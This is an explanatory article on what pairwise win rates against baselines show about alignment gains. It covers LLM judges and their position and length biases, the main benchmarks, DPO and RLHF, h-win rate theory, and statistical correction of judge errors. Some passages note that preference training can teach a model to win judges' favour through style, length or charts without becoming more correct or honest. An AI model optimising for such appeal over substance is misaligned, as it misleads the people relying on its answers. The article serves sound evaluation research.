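# What pairwise win rates against baselines can and cannot show about alignment gains

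## What a win rate is and how alignment papers use it

A win rate compares a new language model, which a paper claims is an improvement, with a baseline model that the researchers chose. Both models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model's answer, with a tie usually counting as half a win. The judge can be a person, but since 2023 it has usually been another language model.

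Much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies on win rates. Typically, researchers propose a training method, report that their model beats the baseline more often than a model trained with an older method does, and conclude that the new method aligns models better. That conclusion can be right, but the win rate depends on the judge, the baseline, the prompts and the rule for ties.

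### One comparison from start to finish

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests that users once typed into a public chatbot site. Two models each write one answer to a prompt from the set, such as a request for a program that finds duplicate files on a disk. The researchers then send the judge a single message with the prompt and both answers, labeled "assistant A" and "assistant B". *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of preference training, reprints the judge's instructions, under which the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers with it and corrects any mistakes it finds. Next it considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where the prompt calls for it, creative. Finally, it picks one of five labels, ranging from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

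An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this position bias on pairs of very similar answers, both from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on only 24%. Near-identical answers are a hard test, but the bias is also large on ordinary pairs. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), GPT-4o compared 15 models with a GPT-4 baseline on two standard benchmarks and had to choose a winner every time. Swapping the order reversed its choice on 58.3% of the pairs in one benchmark and 50.7% in the other.

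The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and call everything else a tie. Another remedy, which needs only one judgment per pair, is to pick the order at random for each prompt so that the errors cancel over the whole set.

What remains is an average. Write v for the value of a prompt: 1 if the new model wins, ½ for a tie, 0 if it loses. Over N prompts,

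win rate = 100 × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that swapping the two models changes the win rate to 100% minus its old value, and that a model compared with itself scores 50%. A win rate of 50% therefore means parity with the baseline, whatever the baseline is. Besides 0, ½ or 1, the value v can be the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the new model's answer.

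Here is a small example with ten prompts, each judged in both orders.

| Prompts | Verdict with the new model first | Verdict with the baseline first | Value of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | new model slightly better | new model slightly better | 1 |
| 5 to 7 | baseline much better | baseline much better | 0 |
| 8 | new model slightly better | baseline slightly better | ½ |
| 9 | tie | tie | ½ |
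| 10 | new model slightly better | tie | ½ |

The values add up to 5.5, which makes a win rate of 55%. Other defensible rules give different results from the same twenty verdicts. Dropping the ties leaves four wins in seven decided prompts, or 57%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) averages the two orders and treats any lean towards one side as a win for that side, so prompt 10 becomes a win and the win rate rises to 60%. According to Yorke, the current version of Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one and a tie as half a win. Under that rule, the new model gets 11.5 points out of 32, or 36%. It still wins more prompts than it loses, but its losses are by larger margins, which this rule weights more heavily.

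The average is also more stable than the individual verdicts. When Yorke reran one judge on the same 500 pairs of answers without changing anything, the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by about one point because most of the changes cancelled out.

Papers use a single baseline mainly to save money. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Judging every model against every other took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while judging them all against the same baseline (the "anchor" of the title) took about 16,500. This shortcut assumes that if model A loses to the baseline and model B beats it, B would also beat A. The paper cites earlier work showing that this does not always hold.

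### What the training does, and what "alignment" means here

The language models in these papers first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains them on example answers to instructions. Later stages of training usually start from the resulting SFT model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose which of two answers they prefer, and researchers fit a reward model to those choices to predict how much people will like a given answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

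Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, credit its popularity to its simplicity and stability. For each answer, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives it and the probability that the SFT model gave it. Call this d₊ for the preferred answer and d₋ for the rejected one. Training minimizes

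−log σ(β(d₊ − d₋)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that researchers set. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both RLHF in its usual form and DPO thus learn from verdicts of the form "this answer is better than that one", and a win rate consists of verdicts of the same form. That match is a large part of its appeal.

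"Alignment" has a narrower meaning in this literature than a newcomer would expect. Liu, Liu and Cohan open by saying that alignment requires models to be helpful, honest and safe, but a footnote defines it, for their purposes, as the general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality responses. The judge's instructions in Arena-Hard fit that definition. They cover helpfulness, relevance and concision, and tell the judge to look for errors, but they contain no question about harm. The documentation of AlpacaEval, another standard benchmark, warns that the benchmark does not measure the harm a model could cause and advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

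A full alignment gain means that a model behaves more as intended, which includes being honest and avoiding harm as well as being helpful. Researchers have to measure honesty and harm separately from win rates, and some do. Luo and colleagues reported win rates and also tested a different model for safety by counting how often it refused harmful requests. Ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate from 72.3% to 70.8% and their modified version raised it to 75.4%, but none of the paper's win rates reflect either change.

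### The main instruments

Five instruments recur in the papers.

| Instrument | Prompts | Baseline | Usual judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | win rate |
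| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | none | GPT-4 | score from 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | whatever users type | none fixed | the users | rating |

AlpacaEval 2 takes its 805 instructions from five older collections. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, is both the baseline and the judge. The judge sees the two answers in random order and produces a single token, the unit in which language models write, without writing out any reasoning. The software reads the probability of each possible choice, so a prompt can count as 0.8 of a win. AlpacaEval reports that a full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes. Papers usually report both the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which uses regression to estimate what the result would be if both answers were equally long.

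Arena-Hard was an attempt to build a harder test without human curators. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted these into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with low average scores, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Most of the 500 selected prompts are technical problems. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

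Version 2.0 has newer baselines and an added set of creative writing prompts. Sources differ on its standard judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4.1 as the default, but Yorke found that the documentation names Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. Two papers that report "Arena-Hard v2.0" may therefore have used different judges.

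MT-Bench often appears in the same results table as the other two, but most papers report it as a score from 1 to 10 rather than a win rate. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. To give the score, the judge sees only one model's answers, so no baseline is needed. Zheng and colleagues noted that these scores may miss subtle differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

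Chatbot Arena relies on people. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website that had gathered over 240,000 votes by early 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above 3 million a year later. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth rejects both answers as bad. The site shows which models they were only after the vote. Since every vote can involve a different pair, there is no common baseline and no simple percentage to report. The site instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score s_i such that

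probability that i beats j = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

The gap between two scores thus gives an expected win rate. The platform, now called Arena, publishes its scores with confidence intervals, and designers of automatic benchmarks try to match its ranking. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because, although it is the largest public human evaluation, its voters may still respond to surface features.

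Votes for the fourth button, "both are bad", offer some evidence for why pairwise verdicts might be preferable to scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when the votes were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People came to expect more of an answer but still agreed about which of two answers was better. This stability is an advantage of win rates over scores, at least with human judges, although stable verdicts can still be wrong.

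### From human judges to model judges

The earliest win rates in this line of work came from human judgments. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often human raters preferred the model's summary to the one a person had written. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper applied the method to general instructions, using paid labellers to compare answers from different models. Human comparison was credible but slow, and few university groups could afford much of it.

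In 2023 language models became good enough to replace human raters as judges. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval reported that a thousand comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours, while its GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes. The judge also matched the majority of human raters slightly more often than a single rater did (69% against 66%). These figures explain why the practice spread so fast. The agreement rates, however, only measure whether the judge picks the answer people like, and AlpacaEval also reported that its crowd workers tended to favour style over factual accuracy.

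The benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 are still in use. In a March 2026 paper, Luo and colleagues report results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench, the first two of which compare their models with OpenAI models from 2023. They replaced the judge for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with the newer GPT-4.1. Their modification of DPO raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.96% to 11.62%, the win rate on Arena-Hard from 19.0% to 23.1%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.49 to 5.79. They also used GPT-5-mini to compare their models on dialogue and summarization with the SFT model and with the answers that human annotators had preferred.

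Other papers from 2026 have moved to Arena-Hard v2.0, but they don't always use it to compute a win rate, so readers can't tell what the researchers measured from a benchmark's name alone. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for example, uses a rubric under that name in which the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language quality.

### Five terms from clinical trials

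Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem when testing whether a new treatment beats an old one. Outcomes vary from patient to patient, and the people running the study often hope for a particular answer. Their vocabulary, which underlies reporting standards such as the CONSORT checklist, applies quite directly to win-rate studies.

An endpoint is the outcome used to judge a study's success, and the primary endpoint is the one researchers name in advance as decisive. In an alignment paper, the endpoint is usually the win rate on some benchmark. If the researchers care about alignment in the full sense, the win rate is a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters, as blood pressure may for strokes.

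The same model can have very different win rates against different baselines. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used the AlpacaEval 2 prompts to test a model trained with ordinary DPO. The model won 11% of the time against GPT-4 and 79% against the SFT model from which it started. The 79% shows that the judge usually preferred the model's responses after DPO training to those from before it, and the 11% shows how far the model still was from a leading model of the day.

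Blinding means keeping whoever assesses an outcome from knowing which side produced it. Chatbot Arena blinds its voters by hiding the models' names until after the vote. A model judge that sees only "assistant A" and "assistant B" is also formally blind, although an answer's length or style may still reveal its source.

Multiplicity is the rise in false positives when researchers make many comparisons and may report any of them. If each of twenty independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one will is 64%. In a win-rate study, each additional benchmark, baseline, training setting or version of the method adds comparisons. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 candidate training objectives on MT-Bench and kept the best. They then took the sensible precaution of testing those on tasks not used in the search.

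Effect size is how large a difference is, not how certain we are that it exists. For a single comparison, it is the distance between the win rate and 50%. For two methods compared against the same baseline, it is the gap between their win rates. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 0.66 points for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, or about five of the 805 prompts. Their gain on Arena-Hard is six times as large in points.

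### Four views of its worth

Researchers disagree about what win rates show. Some consider the win rate the right measure of preference training, because such training aims to produce answers that people prefer, which is what a win rate measures. More cautious researchers think that judges make errors, but that these can be estimated from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons labelled by people, and then corrected for statistically. Sceptics think that winning is a poor stand-in for alignment however accurate the judge, since a model can give more appealing answers without becoming more honest or less harmful. Others would accept win rates as evidence only if researchers fix the endpoint, the baseline and the analysis in writing before they see any results, as in a clinical trial.

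## The case for win rate as the right measure of preference training

Defenders of win rates argue on mathematical grounds that if all we know is which answers people prefer, some form of win rate is the only sound way to score a model. They also argue on practical grounds that automatic win rates are cheap, work on tasks without an answer key, and rank models much as people do.

### From preference data to win rate

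*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) starts from the data used in preference training. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Researchers choose the prompts and the models that write the answers, but the labels come from the judges. Zhang and Ranganath ask what number could summarize a model's performance using only this data, and they set two conditions for it.

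Write P(y beats y₀) for the probability that the judge prefers the new model's answer y to the baseline's answer y₀ on a given prompt. Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, a single prompt to which each model always gives the same answer. Here the score must depend only on that probability and must rise with it:

score = h(P(y beats y₀)),

where h is any strictly increasing function. A measure that broke this rule could give a high score to a model that only ever produces the answer people reject.

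Under prevalence-consistency, if a model answers tersely 70% of the time and at length the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times the score of a model that is always terse plus 0.3 times the score of one that always answers at length. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baseline answers. Each comparison therefore counts in proportion to how often it would come up.

The conclusion follows quickly. Any combination of model, prompts and baseline is a mixture of the simple cases. The first condition fixes the score in each simple case, and the second fixes how to combine them. That leaves only

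score = average of h(P(y beats y₀)) over prompts, new answers and baseline answers.

If h leaves the probability unchanged, the measure is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some differences in probability and shrink others, and Zhang and Ranganath call the results h-win rates. Measures of this form are the only ones that meet both conditions.

### Why reward accuracy and average reward fail

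Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed data set on which a model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. A model trained with DPO gets a pair right if d₊, its shift towards the preferred answer, exceeds d₋, its shift towards the rejected one. But the trained model may hardly ever write anything like these answers, which were collected earlier. Reward accuracy therefore violates prevalence-consistency, because it weights comparisons by how often they occur in the data set instead of how often the model would produce them.

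Training can improve a model's ranking of two stored answers while also making it more likely to write bad answers of a kind that the data set lacks. Reward accuracy then rises while the win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate either. Researchers therefore have a good reason to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by win rate.

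Average reward is a closer rival. It is the mean score that a reward model gives to the new model's answers, and its link to the win rate runs through the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena uses that model to rate whole language models, but reward models apply it to single answers. Each answer has a hidden strength r, and observed preferences are, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, a noisy reflection of these strengths:

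P(y beats y₀) = σ(r(y) − r(y₀)),

where σ is the logistic function. The inverse of σ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P). Applying it to both sides and averaging gives

average logit of P(y beats y₀) = average reward of the new model − average reward of the baseline.

The last term is the same for every model compared against this baseline. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds, ranking models by average reward is the same as ranking them by an h-win rate with the logit as h.

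The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this formula, and they can even be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A win rate doesn't need the assumption because it counts preferences directly.

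Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, average reward and ordinary win rate can rank two models differently. Suppose every baseline answer has a reward of 0. Model A gets a reward of 1 on every prompt, so it wins 73% of the time. Model B gets 4 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, so its average reward is higher, at 1.5. But it wins 98% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second, which gives it a lower win rate of 63%.

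The theorem cannot settle this dispute, since both measures are h-win rates. Zhang and Ranganath do prove that, under Bradley–Terry, a model that always gives the highest-reward answer maximizes every h-win rate against every baseline. Real models don't always give that answer, so which of two models scores higher can still depend on the choice of h.

### How far the theorem reaches

Under the theorem, the researcher chooses the prompts, the baseline and h. A model's win rate is therefore always relative to a particular baseline and set of prompts, and a different baseline can even change how models rank. In the DPO example from the previous section, 11% against GPT-4 and 79% against the SFT model are equally legitimate win rates by this standard.

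The theorem does not cover some popular scores. The length-controlled win rate violates preference-consistency because it can give different scores to two pairs with the same probability of winning. Arena-Hard's current rule violates prevalence-consistency because it counts a strong preference as three wins, which gives extra weight to prompts with lopsided verdicts. Both adjustments may be sensible, but researchers who use them need a different justification.

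Prevalence-consistency is open to dispute because it forces the score to be an average, which someone who cares most about a model's worst answers would reject. A model that gives slightly nicer answers to 99 prompts and a dangerous one to the hundredth scores well on any average of preferences, unless h penalizes a near-certain loss very heavily.

The largest gap in the argument is that recorded preferences may differ from what a researcher wants. Zhang and Ranganath claim only that win rate is the right evaluation given preference data alone. If a researcher also wants answers to be true, and the labels don't track truth, the theorem doesn't show that win rate is the right measure. The theorem also concerns the preferences used to compute the win rate. Many papers train on labels from one source and then use GPT-4 as the judge, so a low win rate could mean that the training failed or that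 GPT-4's preferences differ from those of the original labellers.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments avoid that mismatch. They trained a judge model, used it to relabel two public preference data sets, trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, on the new labels, and used the same judge to compute the win rates. In this setting the win rate was a useful diagnostic. RLHF, which in theory targets win rate most directly, fell well short of the win rates they had predicted for it. Replacing its learned reward model with the judge didn't help. Across many versions of the method, the training loss tracked the win rate more closely than the choice of h did, so they attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimization rather than to its objective.

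Labellers also disagree with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to people with different preferences can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing some people's wishes against others'. DPO has the same problem, and win rates have a version of it. If 60% of people slightly prefer an answer and 40% find it offensive, the answer wins 60% of the time.

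Preferences can conflict with correctness too. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a website where people submitted their own data and voted between two anonymous AI-written analyses. They then showed 500 of these pairs to three LLM judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better charts and the other was more correct. The users chose the more correct analysis in 15 of the 37, while the individual judges chose it in 25 to 29. The sample is small, and "more correct" is the judges' opinion. But if that opinion is right, a model trained to win these users' votes would learn to put charts ahead of sound statistics.

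### The practical case

A request for a travel blog post has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice test. Older automatic metrics compare an answer with reference answers, and Dubois and colleagues note how hard it is to collect references varied enough to cover all the good responses. Neither human voters nor an automatic judge needs references to compare two answers, but the automatic judge is faster and cheaper.

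Automatic comparison is also getting cheaper. Liu and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and asked only for its choice, without any reasoning. This cost about $2 per model, compared with $20 for the standard version, and the resulting ranking matched the human ranking slightly better.

The usual evidence that two rankings match is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When Dubois and colleagues released the length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2024, they compared its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation was 0.98, up from 0.94 for the raw win rate. Many papers have relied on this result, although the improvement was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

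Later figures are lower. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a rival benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.82 for the length-controlled version, based on only nine models. In November 2025 Liu and colleagues published a broader check on 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 ranking, mainly the version that adjusts for answer style. One benchmark was IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a model has followed precise instructions, mostly about format.

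| Source | Models | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.94 | 0.98 | – | – |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | – | 0.82 | 0.86 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Arena adjusted for style | 23 | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.905 | 0.919 |
| Liu and colleagues, Arena unadjusted | 23 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.936 | 0.893 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlations fell because the newer models are stronger and harder to tell apart. In their data, controlling for length no longer improved AlpacaEval's match with Arena. Mistral Small, ranked 71st on Arena, had a length-controlled win rate of 48.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked 18th, had 46.5%. Arena-Hard retained much more of its agreement with Arena than AlpacaEval did.

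IFEval, which mostly checks formatting with a program, reproduced the human ranking about as well as Arena-Hard did, which is awkward for defenders of win rate. The likely reason is that strong models tend to be better at most things, so many different tests will put a varied group of models in roughly the right order. A high correlation with the human ranking is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures what people value in an answer.

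Newer benchmarks and judges have not closed the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Arena-Hard v2.0 on 22 models, using Kendall's coefficient, which usually gives lower values than Spearman's. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation with Arena averaged 0.48, so the two rankings ordered about three in four pairs of models the same way. In Sun and colleagues' study of data analysis, three judges from 2026 each agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of pairs, compared with about 80% reported for GPT-4 in the original MT-Bench study. The judges' rankings of the 12 models in DSArena had Spearman correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since 500 votes spread over 12 models give an imprecise ranking.

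### Near and far pairs

Even a correlation of 0.98 would be weak evidence that a benchmark can correctly order two versions of the same model, which is the comparison most alignment papers make. A benchmark could rank 38 models perfectly except for swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on. It would get all 19 of these neighbouring pairs wrong, yet its Spearman correlation with the true ranking would be 0.996. The coefficient depends mostly on pairs that are far apart in the ranking, which almost any sensible judge gets right.

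Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 real models in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They measured how well automatic rankings agreed with Arena, first on all pairs of models and then on increasingly close ones, leaving out pairs that Arena's voters could not reliably separate. With GPT-4o judging answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, agreement fell by 25 points out of 100 for pairs about 40 Arena rating points apart, a gap at which people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Gao and colleagues name checkpoints tuned from the same base model as an important example of such close pairs.

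Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two texts differ in strength by Δ, the stronger wins with probability σ(Δ), which is 52% for a gap of 0.1 and 95% for a gap of 3. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the size of the gap. A wrong verdict is therefore strong evidence of a faulty judge when the gap is large, but only weak evidence when it is small, because chance would often produce the same verdict.

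Brocai and Becker tested six LLM judges on two sets of 200 texts that people had already rated, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded how often the judge chose the same text. Consistency on pairs with very different ratings predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking (a correlation of 0.90), but consistency on pairs with similar ratings did not (0.25, not significant). On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was consistent on 9% of the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings. Its overall ranking was still almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 72% of those pairs.

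Brocai and Becker use this result to defend LLM judges against the charge of inconsistency. The defence is sound for ranking a wide range of texts, but the same result counts against using these judges to compare checkpoints. They observe that a judge can rank well overall while deciding near pairs by something irrelevant, such as length. If one training method makes answers slightly longer than another does, that judge could favour it for this reason alone, and a high correlation with Arena would not reveal the problem. Brocai and Becker's texts were not model outputs, so the exact figures may not carry over, but they expect near pairs to matter more when the models being ranked are almost equal.

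Making the judge choose does not remove the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI judges compared the answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times and scored them separately 50 times. The forced choices could overstate the evidence for a difference in quality, because the judge must pick a winner even when two answers are nearly equal.

### What a well-run win rate supports

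A win rate supports a claim about which of two particular models a judge prefers. Suppose researchers compare a trained model directly with the SFT model it started from, use the same prompts and settings for both, and show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A win rate clearly above 50% then shows that training caused the answers to shift toward what this judge prefers, which neither reward accuracy nor a falling loss can show.

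If the judge's verdicts reflect the same preferences as the training labels, researchers can make the stronger claim that preference training achieved its goal. To show this, they would need to compare the judge's verdicts with new labels from the original labelers, on answers written by the trained model.

Researchers can also use a benchmark such as Arena-Hard to predict roughly how human voters would rank models that differ widely. If two training methods give similar results, a direct comparison of the two models is better evidence, provided the researchers have checked the judge's verdicts against people's on equally close pairs.

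## The case for correcting judge errors statistically

An LLM judge that often disagrees with people can still be useful if researchers know how often it disagrees and in which direction. Researchers who favour correcting win rates treat the judge like a medical screening test. A doctor who knows the test's error rates can work out the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive, even though the two differ.

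### Two error rates and one equation

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply to LLM judges a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. The true win rate, θ, is the share of prompts on which people prefer the new model's answer. The simplest version of the formula leaves out ties and describes the judge with two numbers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it picks the new model's answer when people prefer that answer. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it picks the baseline's answer when people prefer the baseline's.

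The judge can record a win for the new model either rightly, when people agree, or wrongly, when they prefer the baseline. Adding the two gives the observed win rate:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected one:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The formula needs q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, which means that the judge must do better than a coin flip.

Suppose that q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and that people prefer each model on half the prompts. The judge correctly picks the new model on 45% of the prompts and wrongly picks it on another 15%, so the observed win rate is 60%. A paper would report a win rate ten points above parity, even though people have no overall preference. Putting 0.6 into the formula returns the true 50%.

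Now suppose that both rates are 0.8 and that people prefer the new model on 60% of prompts. The judge records 48% rightly and 8% wrongly, which makes 56%. When the two rates have the same value q, the lead shrinks by a fixed factor:

p − ½ = (2q − 1)(θ − ½).

Uneven errors can therefore show a gain where none exists, while even errors can only make a real gain look smaller. The usual check on a judge, its rate of agreement with people, doesn't distinguish the two cases. If people like both models equally, both of these judges agree with them on 80% of prompts, but the judge with uneven errors gives a win rate of 60% and the other gives 50%.

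Errors can be uneven even when the judge doesn't know which answer came from the new model, because the two models' answers may differ in some trait that the judge overrates. If the new model writes longer answers and the judge overrates length, q₁ goes up and q₀ goes down. Both numbers therefore depend on the pair of models as well as the judge, and they can change when the new model does.

### The price of not knowing the error rates

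In practice researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, which the judge labels too. The estimate of q₁ is the judge's success rate on pairs where people preferred the new model, and q₀ comes from the rest. With n judged prompts, m₁ calibration pairs of the first kind and m₀ of the second, the variance of the corrected win rate is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

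With the uneven judge from the first example, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 100 calibration pairs of each kind, the raw win rate is 60%. This is wrong, even though its margin of error is only about 3 points. The corrected win rate is 50%, with a margin of about 11 points. Even unlimited prompts would only reduce that margin to 9 points, and reducing it further would require more human labels. Many gains reported in alignment papers are smaller than 9 points.

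Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena. They paired answers from each of six 2023 models with those of randomly chosen opponents and treated the human votes as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. In each of 100 trials, they set aside a random 10% of the pairs for calibration and estimated the win rates on the rest. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

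That width matters when ranking models. In the same data, people preferred GPT-4 on 85% of its pairs and Claude-v1 on 79%, and the fourth- and fifth-place models were also only about six points apart. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
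| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction greatly improved the rankings from two judges whose raw verdicts almost never gave the right order. It made GPT-4.1's mostly correct ranking worse, because using a small calibration set added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With four times as many labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too.

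A researcher with 200 human labels could use them to calibrate the judge, or could simply count how often people preferred the new model. Lee and colleagues calculated that calibration gives the more precise answer only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, assuming its two error rates are equal and judging is free. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the two models are evenly matched, calibrating with 200 labels is about as precise as counting preferences in 112. None of seven judges tested on Arena comparisons with the model Alpaca-13B was accurate enough for calibration to be more precise, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On the easier AlpacaEval data, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

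### Using the human labels twice

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses human labels only to learn about the judge and discards what they reveal directly about the two models. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both. In its basic form,

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all prompts + (people's win rate − judge's win rate) on the labelled prompts.

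If the judge gives the new model a 60% win rate overall, but gives it 62 wins on 100 labelled prompts where people give it 52, the correction subtracts 10 points and the corrected win rate is 50%. A later version of the method multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they predict people's. If they predict poorly, the weight is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With large samples, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

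Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled prompts to be a random sample of the prompts in the comparison, so that the judge's average error is the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen formula is less strict and requires only that q₁ and q₀ be the same in both. When Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set whose true rate differed from the one they wanted to estimate, prediction-powered inference gave biased estimates and their own method did not.

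*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The paper lists win rates as future work, but the formula above applies to them because it works for any average.

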